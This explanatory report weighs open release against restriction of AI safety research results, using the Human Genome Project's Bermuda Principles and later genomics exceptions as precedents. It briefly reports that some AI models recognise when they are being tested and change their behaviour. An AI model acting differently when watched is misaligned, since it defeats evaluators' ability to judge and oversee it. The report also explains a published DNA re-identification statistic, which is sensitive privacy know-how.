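# Open sharing versus restriction of results in international AI safety research

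## What can be done with a research result besides publishing it or hiding it?

Intergovernmental AI safety bodies, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"), carry out, fund or assess research on the risks of advanced AI, and must decide who may see the results. They have several options between publishing a result and keeping it secret, and can use more than one in a single project. Public debate about this decision tends to focus on the choice between openness and secrecy.

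### What safety research produces

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, limits the field to technical work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It divides this work into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development covers methods that engineers apply before a system goes into use, and control covers monitoring a running system and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience prepares for the failures and misuse that happen anyway.

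*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes safety research as having to give evidence of what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it, whereas most AI research aims to show what a system can do. The 0.1% of test cases that a system fails are therefore more informative than its 99.9% score. Releasing the results is awkward because engineers need a careful record of the failures to repair the system, but that record may be just as useful to someone who wants to reproduce them.

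Much of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a team tests whether a model can break into computer networks. Its headline finding might be that the model succeeded in a third of its attempts. The team also has a method (how it set up the attempts and got the best performance from the model), a test set of tasks, and the code that runs and scores them. It may also have a new trained model, because testers sometimes retrain an openly available one to find out how much harm it could do if misused. Each of these is a result, in the broad sense of anything a project produces that its makers can pass on, and so are datasets and incident reports.

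Different people need different parts of a research result. A minister can work from the main finding. Another laboratory needs the method and the tasks to repeat the test, and the model's developer needs the record of successful attacks to block them. The parts also differ in how dangerous they are. An attacker learns little from the success rate alone but could use a retrained model immediately.

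*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts end up in the answers of AI search tools, is an example of partial release. The researchers published their measurements, reasoning that defenders need them and that manipulators can already buy the know-how. They withheld their templates for generating content and other tools that would make manipulation easier.

The parts of a result cannot always be separated neatly. Irene Solaiman, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), sorted what a developer can release into access to the model, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components they need to build a copy. These groups overlap because training data helps with risk analysis but is also needed to replicate the model. Partial release can also defeat its purpose. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026),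 a survey of AI models for satellite imagery, found that 39% of papers released no weights, the numerical values a model learns in training and a user needs to run it. In 19% of all the papers surveyed, the code was public but the model was not, so anyone who wanted to reuse the work would have had to attempt the training again.

### From open release to classification

The main options, running roughly from the most open to the most closed, are these:

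- Open release: anyone can have the result, without conditions on who they are. US policy requires free public access, with no embargo, to publications and supporting data from federally funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025).
- Release after a delay: everyone gets the result, but only after a set date or event. The US National Archives opens individual census returns 72 years after the count.
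- Coordinated disclosure: those who can fix a weakness hear of it first, and the public hears after an agreed delay. Researchers who find a flaw in a web browser commonly give its maker about 90 days before they publish.
- Publication with details removed: the finding and the evidence for it are public, and the part that would make copying easy is missing. Drug companies, in an example of Navaie's, publish trial protocols and data on adverse events without publishing how they synthesise the drug.
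- Controlled access: only applicants who pass a vetting and accept conditions of use receive the result. UK Biobank, a store of health and genetic data from half a million volunteers, works this way.
- Sharing among governments: the result stays with the authorities of participating states. States report thefts and losses of nuclear material to a database at the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the detailed entries go to the other participants and not to the public.
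- Classification: the law forbids disclosure to anyone without official clearance. The design of nuclear weapons is the standard case.

The order is only approximate, and delay is the hardest item to place. In Navaie's four-level scheme for AI safety results, delayed release comes last, after redaction and controlled access. Researchers immediately announce that a restricted result exists and why they are withholding it, then release it once the risk has fallen or a defence exists, which could take years or never happen. A fixed six-month embargo is much less restrictive.

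An institution can also disclose that a result exists without disclosing its content. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside assessments of leading AI developers, lists options including complete silence, a notice giving only the developer's name and the purpose and dates of the review, and a summary of the main findings, the evaluators' access and the limits of their work. A contract could let the developer block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates.

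Different audiences can also receive different versions of a result. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favoured sharing general insights widely and keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some wanted the level of detail to depend on a recipient's security clearance or legal mandate. Release can also happen in stages. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed starting with papers and a description of the architecture, then letting people query the model on its developer's servers, and releasing the weights only once the model's safety was better understood.

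### Information hazards and dual-use research

The usual reason for choosing a more closed option is an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways information can cause harm. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs only the general idea, because a capable reader can work out the rest; sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent fact that was already public, sparing an adversary the search. Removing details from a paper reduces a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard, since the headline finding may itself be the dangerous idea.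 Conspicuous removal can also make an attention hazard worse. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a book he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of the information are so much larger than the risk. When the danger comes from people having incomplete information, the remedy may be to tell them more.

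Biologists and health officials use a related term, dual-use research. The World Health Organization (WHO) *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) defines this as research that has peaceful and beneficial aims but could yield knowledge, methods or products that someone might deliberately misuse to endanger health or the environment. WHO wrote the definition for the life sciences but considers the principles applicable to other fields. Because the definition covers a great deal of ordinary science, regulators use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, which someone could easily misapply with little or no modification. The definition from the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the government, is reproduced in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* and also requires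 that the misuse pose a significant threat with broad potential consequences.

Neither definition sets a threshold for how much risk is too much. The WHO framework uses "hazard" for anything that could cause harm, and "risk" only after someone has considered how likely and how bad the harm would be. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that the life sciences still have no international standard for making that assessment. Journals that screen manuscripts do so voluntarily and unevenly.

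### Doing the research, publishing it, telling someone

Discussions of dangerous research often fail to separate the decisions of whether to do the work, whether to publish it, and whom to tell. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, defined the dual-use problem to cover both creating and disseminating knowledge. *The dual use of research ethics committees* makes a finer distinction between possible duties to stop research, to inform public authorities, and not to publish.

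Whether to do a study, whether to publish it and whom to tell about it are separate decisions. A team can finish a study, publish nothing and still warn the manufacturer whose product is at fault. It can also publish the general finding and give the particulars only to the police. If the team never starts the study, it has no findings to leak, but also none to warn anyone with. Restricting results therefore differs in kind from restricting research, because the knowledge already exists and somebody has to guard it. Bostrom illustrated the danger of leaks with military research, where spies obtain the blueprints of a new weapon and the country that invented it ends up fighting against it.

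In the life sciences, the debate has centred on results since the anthrax letters of 2001 made bioterrorism a public fear, according to *Between Scylla and Charybdis*. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* objects to that focus, arguing that a single piece of research seldom amounts to a weapon because anyone who wanted to exploit it would also have to overcome barriers that no publication removes. If that is right, a reviewer who looks only at the text of a paper will tend to overrate the danger.

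In the United States, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) applies one rule to both the conduct and the reporting of federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish. It was issued when officials feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology, although a National Academy of Sciences study had found that open scientific communication was a minor channel. An agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant, and must review the grant periodically afterwards. If it does not classify the work, it may not restrict how the research is conducted or reported unless a statute provides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service found that this framework has largely survived, but newer rules regulate the researchers themselves, requiring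 them to disclose foreign ties and barring some of them from certain foreign recruitment programmes.

### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Supporters of openness argue that other scientists can test a claim only if they can see how it was reached. Such tests appear to be rare in AI safety. When Navaie coded ten papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though this was a tiny sample with a single coder. Open results also spare the next team from building the same tools again. Another argument is accountability, since taxpayers fund much of the research. Arthur Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes at length, complained that officials who control secrets may come to value them for the status they bring. Fair access matters too, especially for an international body. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*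 (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that models with openly downloadable weights bring significant benefits to people and institutions with fewer resources. Those groups would probably be the last to get access under any system of vetting.

Results may be restricted because they could be misused and because release is permanent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public, and users can more easily strip out the safeguards and run the model where no one is watching. A technique that makes a model more reliable can also make it more powerful, so a company or country that shares it may strengthen a competitor, even one that has no wish to harm anyone. Tests also lose their value when models train on the questions, and some models can now recognise that they are being tested and change their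 behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends removing the cues that reveal an evaluation, which is harder if the full test has been published.

Genomics and bird flu research offer useful precedents because scientists in both fields had to decide, across borders and under pressure, how openly to share results. In the Bermuda Principles of 1996, genome laboratories agreed to release their data within a day. In 2011 and 2012, governments, journals and researchers fought over whether to publish two papers on bird flu transmission in full. The comparison with AI may fail because public money paid for most of that work, while private companies hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI. Misusing a virus experiment also takes a laboratory and uncommon skill, whereas anyone with suitable computers can run a copied model immediately.

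## How did genome researchers come to release data within a day?

In the Bermuda Principles of 1996, laboratories in the Human Genome Project agreed to put human DNA sequence online as they produced it, in some cases every day. Several governments and a British charity paid for the project, which read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA between 1990 and 2003. The agreement is a well-known case of prepublication release, in which researchers make data public before publishing their own paper on it.

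At a meeting in 1996, genome researchers agreed to make new information freely available within 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history based on interviews, private notes and a transcript of the meeting, found that the agreement was less unanimous than popular accounts suggest and that many laboratories did not release data daily. One such account, yourgenome's educational web page *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*, says that everyone involved agreed.

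### Data sharing before 1996

Biologists normally released data when they published a paper, and sometimes later. David Haussler, who helped put the first assembled human genome online, said that successful investigators used to hold on to their data for as long as they could (Powell, 2021, *The broken promise that undermines human genome research*). By 1992 at least 36 journals required authors to deposit DNA sequences in a public database, but the editor of *Nature* refused to require it, and some sequences reached the databases a year or more after the paper. The Protein Data Bank, which stores protein structures, let contributors restrict some data for up to four years after publication.

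Secrecy was worst among teams searching for disease genes. Finding one could take ten years, and the first team to do so got the credit and perhaps a patent, so rivals often kept data and materials from each other even after publishing.

In the early 1990s, the project's two American funders, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, required their grantees to release data within six months of producing it. This gave researchers time to check their results, get some scientific advantage from them and apply for patents. The deadline was generous enough that the NIH had little trouble enforcing it.

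### The worm community

The habit of sharing results much faster came from biologists who studied *C. elegans*, a nematode worm about a millimetre long. Sydney Brenner started this research in Cambridge, England, in the 1960s. Scientists who had worked with him set up their own laboratories and divided the study of the worm by anatomical system, so each group needed to know what the others had found. The projects took years, and Brenner's institute seldom pressed its staff to publish quickly. Worm biologists therefore shared unpublished results at workshops and in a newsletter, the *Worm Breeder's Gazette*. Some disliked this, especially students and untenured staff who needed publications.

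In 1983 John Sulston, one of Brenner's colleagues, began a physical map of the worm's genome, an ordered set of overlapping DNA fragments. One or two central laboratories could produce the fragments, but matching them to known genes required the whole community's help. Sulston therefore sent out his data as early as he could. Computer networks were so slow that he often had to wait a month or more and then send magnetic tapes by post. Robert Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis became his main partner. In 1989 James Watson, who ran the NIH's genome programme, saw the nearly finished map taped to a wall at a conference and decided that the human project should copy the worm community's methods.

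Daily release came later and depended on better software. Sequencing machines produce fragments that a computer assembles into longer stretches, and staff then correct the errors and gaps by hand to make "finished" sequence. Until 1993 Sulston and Waterston held back their unfinished data because they did not want colleagues to build on mistakes. As the assembly programs improved, they offered the unfinished data to other worm biologists on request in early 1994, and by the end of that year they were posting it online for anyone. Sulston told Waterston that an absolute rule of immediate release, for human as well as worm sequence, was a key step in winning other researchers' trust.

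Even these two laboratories did not always release data within a day. Maxson Jones and colleagues found that in January 1996 St. Louis was posting data nightly, but Sulston's Sanger Centre, the largest sequencing laboratory in the world, was posting weekly. The Centre had already issued a press release announcing daily posting.

### What the delegates agreed in Bermuda

The Wellcome Trust, the British charity that funded the Sanger Centre's human sequencing, invited about 50 scientists and officials to a hotel in Bermuda from 25 to 28 February 1996. About 99% of the human genome was still unsequenced. In his memoir of the project, *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) recalled that laboratories were duplicating each other's work and crowding into regions thought to contain genes for major diseases. In the final session, Sulston drafted a statement on a whiteboard while Waterston led the discussion.

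The Human Genome Organisation (HUGO), an association of genome scientists, published the agreed version, which appears in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Policies on Release of Human Genomic Sequence Data*. Its terms were:

- The agreement applied to all human genomic sequence from centres that received funding for large-scale sequencing.
- Centres should release unfinished assemblies "as soon as possible". Some centres would automatically release those longer than 1 kilobase (1,000 letters of DNA) every day.
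- Finished sequence, with notes on its known features, should go to the public databases immediately.
- All of it should be free and in the public domain, so that no large centre gained "a privileged position" in exploiting or controlling the sequence.
- Centres should tell HUGO which regions they planned to sequence, and HUGO would list these plans online.

The public databases were GenBank in the United States and its European and Japanese counterparts, and all three copied each other's entries daily. They did not yet take unfinished sequence, so laboratories posted it on their own websites until GenBank opened a section for it in 1997 or 1998. Michael Morgan, who organised the meeting for the Wellcome Trust, later wrote in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* (2011) that the rule barred any privileged "first sight or use". It applied even to the laboratory that had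 produced the data. One delegate said that the central worm laboratories strictly avoided using their sequence before anyone else could.

The choice of a day, rather than a week or a month, was contentious. Two mapping projects had recently cut their release delay from 90 days to 30, and a plant genome project allowed three months. Some delegates asked why human sequencing could not follow one of those examples. Sulston answered that daily posting was only a "prerelease", which people could use or ignore, and that it prevented duplication and any suspicion that large centres were exploiting the data unfairly. Mark Guyer, an NIH official, noted after the meeting that weekly release might be enough.

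A second meeting in Bermuda in early 1997 reaffirmed the principles and raised the threshold for daily release to 2 kilobases. Later summaries, such as Guyer's *Statement on the Rapid Release of Genomic DNA Sequence*, therefore give the threshold as 1–2 kilobases, with release within 24 hours. Delegates also agreed that finished sequence should contain at most one error in 10,000 letters. A centre could now reserve a region for no longer than a year. Its total claims could not exceed about three times the sequence it had released in the previous year, so a centre that held back data would lose its claims.

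### How the agreement became a funding condition

The delegates had voted as individuals, and most could not commit their employers or governments. The newsletter report on the meeting called the vote unanimous. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's genome programme, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Maynard Olson, a leading yeast geneticist who had boycotted the meeting, doubted that even a majority had supported the principles.

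Funders made the agreement binding. The Wellcome Trust made it a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. That April, the NIH's genome institute, now called the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), required the laboratories in its pilot programme to release data rapidly, but set no deadline. Its April 1997 policy required release within 24 hours for assemblies of 2 kilobases or more. The Department of Energy never issued a formal policy, but was complying by 1998. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, so by early 1998 formal rules covered most of the work. The project extended the principles to the mouse and its other laboratory organisms later that year, and admitted China in 1999 on condition that Chinese funders accepted daily release.

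Because of technical problems, some centres released data only every three months in 1997, and similar difficulties continued in 1998. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the daily rule survived partly because it was aspirational. A laboratory could miss the 24-hour deadline without being expelled, as long as it released data well before publication.

### Errors, credit and patents

Olson's main complaint was about quality. He said supervisors needed more than 24 hours to find out whether a machine was running properly or a technician knew what they were doing. Another delegate disliked "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see what had gone wrong in the past two weeks. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, who worked at a non-profit sequencing institute in Maryland, argued in *Science* that researchers should be cautious about releasing unreviewed data. They did not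 mind if some centres chose nightly release, but objected to imposing it on everyone. The Sanger Centre dealt with the problem by labelling unfinished data as incomplete and possibly wrong, and letting users decide what to do with it.

Researchers also worried that others would use their data to publish first. The search for *BRCA2*, a gene linked to breast cancer, showed that release could help the people who took this risk. Michael Stratton's team in Britain was racing Myriad Genetics, an American company, to find the gene. Stratton's team let the Sanger Centre sequence the region, although the results would be public at once and might help Myriad. The data went online on 23 November 1995. Within two weeks, Sulston wrote, Stratton's team had confirmed one mutation it had already found and discovered five more. Myriad heard of the discovery despite Stratton's efforts to keep it secret, located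 the gene, and applied for a patent the day before his paper appeared.

Patents were also a reason for releasing data quickly. An inventor can patent only something new, so putting a sequence online made it harder for anyone to patent a gene fragment whose function was unknown. NIH officials could not simply forbid such patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 gave universities and small businesses first rights to inventions made with federal money. The NIH could only discourage its grantees from applying and watch whether they did.

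Many delegates had no objection to patents on genes with a known use, and some hoped that freely available sequence data would encourage such patents. In the United States, an inventor could apply for a patent up to a year after the information became public. Many other countries had no such grace period, so daily release could also rule out patents on real inventions there. When President Clinton and Prime Minister Blair endorsed the rapid release of raw genome data in March 2000, investors mistakenly thought they were opposing all gene patents, and biotechnology shares fell sharply.

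### National funders

Germany's policy conflicted most directly with the principles. Its research ministry had promised eight drug and chemical companies early access to data from the national genome programme. Laboratories could keep new data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months to negotiate licences or partnerships before the data became public. In March 1997 the heads of the two American genome programmes told the ministry that these restrictions by definition excluded Germany from the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing consortium, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly DM20 million unless he could publish immediately. The ministry suspended the companies' privilege that month and had formally ended it for the sequencing laboratories by the 1998 meeting. Other laboratories in the programme remained under the old policy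 until 2004. The ministry later said it could not trace any patents to the arrangement.

Japan's science agency reviewed finished sequence before release, which could delay it by up to six months. In 1998 the American funders and the Wellcome Trust warned that incomplete compliance might have significant consequences for international cooperation. The agency never adopted the principles in writing, but it let its scientists release data as members of the project, under what Yoshiyuki Sakaki, who led the Japanese sequencing work, called a "non-written agreement". The French national sequencing centre followed the principles in its own projects but could not promise to do so in collaborations with other laboratories.

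The rule therefore spread without every government changing its general policy. Germany and Japan found ways to exempt the few laboratories that needed to comply from that policy, because their scientists wanted to stay in the project. An intergovernmental body could do the same if some members cannot accept a common rule for all their research. It would also have to consider how the rule was imposed. Everyone knew that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust could have sequenced the whole genome without partners. Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's programme, said the principles sounded "like a declaration of war" on groups whose governments took a different view.

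### Competition from Celera

In May 1998 Venter announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome in three years with at least $300 million from a maker of scientific instruments. Sulston recalled that Celera promised to release data every three months and to seek patents on only 200 to 300 genes. He and his colleagues doubted that a company could make money selling genomic information while giving it away. Celera planned to charge subscribers for access to its database, and nothing obliged it to keep its promise of quarterly release.

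The announcement threatened the public project's funding. At a congressional hearing in June, Collins argued that the project was still necessary because it released data within 24 hours and discouraged patents, whereas Celera's shareholders might decide to stop giving data away. The project kept its funding. Waterston thought the Bermuda agreement might not have had the same impact without a rival for comparison.

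Free release put the public project at a disadvantage, because Celera could and did use its data. The project's leaders kept to the principles anyway and sped up their work, concentrating the sequencing in five large centres and aiming for a draft by 2001. The two sides announced a joint finish in June 2000. When *Science* published Celera's genome the following year, it let the company keep the data on its own website. Academic researchers had free access, but most users needed an expensive subscription to obtain more than a megabase (a million letters). Celera never made the quarterly releases it had promised, though Morgan notes that it eventually deposited its sequence in GenBank.

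The economist Heidi Williams later compared genes that the public project sequenced first with genes that were initially available only under Celera's restrictions. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, she found that the openly released genes received 20–30% more scientific citations, with a similar increase in the development of diagnostic tests. This is good evidence that free access was more productive than Celera's terms, but it does not show that data had to be released within a day. The historians point out that daily release was not necessary to beat a competitor that published every three months. The yeast and mouse projects had shared data before publication on slower schedules.

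### Conditions that helped the rule to work

Several features of the Human Genome Project made rapid release easier to agree on and enforce. No one can tell from one successful project which of these features were essential, and an intergovernmental AI safety body would find some of them harder to reproduce.

Few groups produced the sequence data. The people who mattered could fit in one hotel meeting room, and after 1999 five centres did most of the sequencing. These centres also had the staff and equipment to post data every day, which smaller laboratories often lacked. The yeast project, with laboratories in Europe, Canada, Japan and the United States, was slower to share some of its data, although disputes over credit may have mattered as much as the number of participants. A handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, so an AI safety body would have few developers to persuade.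 Many more groups can test models that anyone can download, so getting them all to agree would be harder.

Morgan remembered that scientists needed to hear from their funding agencies that they would get no grant unless they complied. Laboratories also had an incentive to comply because no ambitious sequencing laboratory wanted to be left out of the project. An AI safety body could set the same condition for research it pays for, but it would have no grant to withhold from a company that funds its own tests. It would have to rely on law or offer the company something it wanted in return.

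Compliance was easy to check because centres announced which regions they would sequence, and anyone could compare those plans with the data online. At the annual meetings, delegates compared each centre's output with what it had promised. One American official called this "punishment by public humiliation". These checks also helped with distrust between countries, since some of the smaller ones suspected the United States of promising free release while also seeking patents. An unpublished AI evaluation leaves no obvious gap in a database, so a safety body would need participants to register their tests in advance for outsiders to tell that results were missing.

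The project could use existing shared databases. GenBank and its partners had exchanged sequences since the 1980s, and DNA sequence is easy to store in a common format. Governments could pay for a similar repository for AI safety results, but it would have to hold much less uniform material, including code, test tasks and incident reports. Agreeing on what to submit would probably take longer than building the database.

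Finally, people thought the data was harmless. The objections that Maxson Jones and colleagues describe were about errors, credit and money, and none was about using the sequence as a weapon. The project did set aside part of its budget to study problems such as genetic discrimination, but a reference sequence that did not identify its donors posed little risk to them. Genomics later put much of the data that can identify a person under controlled access. Some of an AI safety body's results, such as records of successful attacks, could cause harm, so it could limit automatic daily release to kinds of results that it had already judged safe.

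## What exceptions did genomics later make to open release?

After the Human Genome Project ended in 2003, genome researchers kept releasing data early, but they attached conditions as different groups objected. The scientists who produced the data wanted to publish on it first. People whose DNA was studied had a claim to privacy. Countries that supplied virus samples wanted vaccines in return, and the US government decided that institutions in some countries should have no access to Americans' genetic data.

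The field had also outgrown the small group from five nations that met in Bermuda. *Beyond Bermuda* (Cook-Deegan, 2017) reports that by 2017 the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an association that promotes data sharing, had more than 800 members from 70 countries. The members included companies and hospitals, which had different uses for the data and were subject to different national laws.

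### The scientists who produce the data

Daily release let anyone analyse a laboratory's data before the laboratory did. In January 2003 about 40 sequencers, data users and journal editors met in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, to address this. The meeting's report, the Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003), reaffirmed the Bermuda Principles and extended them to raw sequence. It also recommended prepublication release for other "community resource projects", which scientists set up mainly to create data or materials for the whole field. It left early release voluntary for researchers whose main aim was to answer a question of their own.

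The Fort Lauderdale agreement gave each party its own duties:

- Funders would decide which projects were community resources, make free release a condition of the grant, and support central databases. They would also give the producers enough money to analyse their own data.
- Producers would release their data immediately and without restriction. Where feasible, they would first publish a description of what they planned to produce and analyse, which others could cite.
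- Users would cite the source and respect the producers' interest in publishing a major paper on their own data.

The users' duty was a matter of etiquette. The delegates accepted that guaranteeing producers the chance to publish first would require restrictions that defeated the purpose of release, so they asked producers to treat occasional bad manners as "a necessary risk".

This left room for argument. Berkeley Lab's *Updating the Genome Data Sharing Agreement* describes years of debate over whether data producers had a tacit right to publish first. *Toward unrestricted use of public genomic data*, a 2019 policy article in *Science* with 50 coauthors, called for an end to such restrictions.

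Other projects set temporary restrictions instead. The Genetic Association Information Network, which searched for genetic variants linked to disease, gave qualified researchers its data immediately, but for nine months only the scientists who had contributed the data could submit papers or conference abstracts based on it. *Sharing Data to Build a Medical Information Commons* (Cook-Deegan, Ankeny and Maxson Jones, 2017) describes this as a marked departure from the Bermuda Principles, made because the contributing laboratories varied so much in size and purpose.

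A workshop in Toronto in May 2009 recommended extending prepublication release to large reference datasets in other fields, including protein data, chemical structures and some clinical collections. Producers could use a short "marker paper" to claim a protected period, ideally no longer than a year, in which to publish the first overall analysis of their dataset. Anyone could publish on a different question at any time, as long as they cited the source. If their work overlapped with the producers' plans, the two sides were supposed to talk and perhaps publish together.

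The Toronto terms gave data producers some career protection while still letting everyone else use the data. An intergovernmental AI safety body could make the same offer to a team that builds a new dataset or evaluation. But the Toronto arrangement relied on journals and funders, which had influence over data users because most users also wanted to publish. A similar arrangement for AI would not stop a company from quietly using a shared test to improve its product.

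### The people whose DNA is studied

Studies that followed the Human Genome Project compared the DNA of thousands of patients with that of healthy people, so each record was linked to a person's medical history. Removing names was not enough to protect these people. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* cites a 2004 finding that as few as 30 to 80 variable positions in a person's DNA can single them out.

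In 2006 NIH set up the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), which had two levels of access. Anyone could use the public level. To see individual records, researchers had to explain their purpose to a committee and promise to keep the data confidential and secure. The public level included pooled statistics, such as the share of patients in a study who carried a particular DNA letter. Researchers assumed that no one could identify individuals from these statistics.

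Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that it did not. Their method adds up tiny clues from many positions in the genome. Suppose a study pools the DNA of 100 patients, and at one position half of the copies in the general population carry the letter A and half carry G. Everyone has two copies. If one patient has two As, the expected share of A in the pool rises from 50% to 50.5%, because that patient has 100% and the other 99 average 50%. A patient with two Gs would lower the expected share to 49.5%, so in both cases the pool shifts slightly towards the patient's DNA.

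A single position reveals almost nothing, because chance differences in who else joined the study shift the share by about 3.5 points, while a person's own DNA shifts it by only half a point. But the chance differences move the pool towards that person at some positions and away at others, whereas the person's own DNA always moves it towards them. Averaging over 10,000 independent positions of this kind reduces the random variation to about 0.035 points and leaves the effect of the person's DNA at half a point, about 14 times as large. The difference is less clear in real data because people tend to inherit neighbouring positions together.

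Homer and colleagues measured the pull at each position as

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the share of A in the person's own DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), P is the share in a reference population, and M is the share in the pool. For the patient with two As, D is |1 − 0.5| − |1 − 0.505|, or 0.005. If D averages clearly above zero across the genome, the person is probably in the pool. The team tested the method on eight laboratory mixtures containing DNA from between two and more than 200 people. It could detect people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA.

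Homer and colleagues presented the method mainly as a forensic tool, but it could also reveal whether a person had taken part in a medical study and, if the pool consisted of patients, what disease that person had. An attacker would already need a detailed DNA profile of the person, covering at least 10,000 positions according to NIH (2008), and a reference population of similar ancestry. *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, a later statistical analysis, objected that Homer and colleagues had tested their measure in simulations without working out its theoretical properties.

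Without waiting for that analysis, NIH removed the pooled statistics from its public websites on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper appeared. The closed databases covered more than 60,000 patients, and scientists had begun posting the data only eight months earlier, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report quoted in Open Access News' *NIH takes two OA DNA databases offline to protect patient privacy* (2008). The Broad Institute in Boston and a British consortium funded by the Wellcome Trust also withdrew their pooled data. Researchers could still apply to NIH for access. The agency knew of no case in which anyone had used the method against its data, and David Craig, who led the research, said the danger sounded "kind of farfetched", as quoted in The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access*.

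Ten years later NIH reopened the pooled results of most studies. Green (2018) explained in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers* that the agency still knew of no one who had matched a person to a study this way, except in research to show that it was possible. Scientists had meanwhile kept publishing similar statistics in journals and their own databases, so the closure had restricted only some of the available data. NIH kept controls for studies with greater privacy risks, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatised conditions.

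### The countries that supply samples

Some governments objected that free sharing mainly benefited others. Since 1952, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a network coordinated by WHO, which passed suitable strains to vaccine makers. The countries that sent the viruses had no particular claim on the vaccines. In late 2006 Indonesia, where H5N1 bird flu had killed more people than in any other country, stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, complained that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain and that Indonesians might be unable to afford it. She claimed that Indonesia had sovereignty over viruses found there, citing the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, which recognises states' rights over their genetic resources.

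GISAID, a database of influenza sequences that opened in 2008, offers free access, but users must identify themselves and agree to its terms. They must credit the laboratories that collected and sequenced a virus, try to collaborate with them, and share the data only with other registered users. GenBank requires none of this. Laboratories that worried about losing credit had more reason to trust GISAID, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they deposited more than 15 million coronavirus genomes there. But the terms also made it harder to combine the sequences with other data and republish them. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter urging colleagues to use databases without such restrictions.

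WHO's members did not agree on terms for sharing the virus samples themselves until May 2011. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and vaccine makers that receive them sign contracts to give something in return, with options such as donating to WHO at least 10% of the vaccine they produce during a pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay half its running costs. The contracts cover physical samples but not genetic sequences, and this gap matters more as companies learn to develop vaccines from sequences alone.

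The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend this bargain to other pathogens and their sequences. An annex on access and benefit sharing is to set out the details, and no country can sign the agreement until governments adopt the annex, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Governments missed their first deadline for the annex, and WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time. That September they were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, an account from the campaign group Third World Network, reports that they had not decided whether to exclude influenza.

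After two more weeks of talks in November 2026, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026)). Governments now aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

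### National security

In February 2024 President Biden ordered the Justice Department to write rules to keep Americans' sensitive personal data from certain countries. The rules took effect on 8 April 2025, four days after NIH closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025). A further NIH policy, in force since October 2025, prohibits sharing human biological samples with the same countries, with few exceptions. This ban also covers indirect transfers, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's summary, *National Institutes of Health Announces New Restrictions* (2025).

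Under the privacy controls, a dbGaP committee considers who an applicant is and what they want to study. A cancer researcher in Shanghai cannot qualify under the 2025 rules, even with a harmless project and excellent data security.

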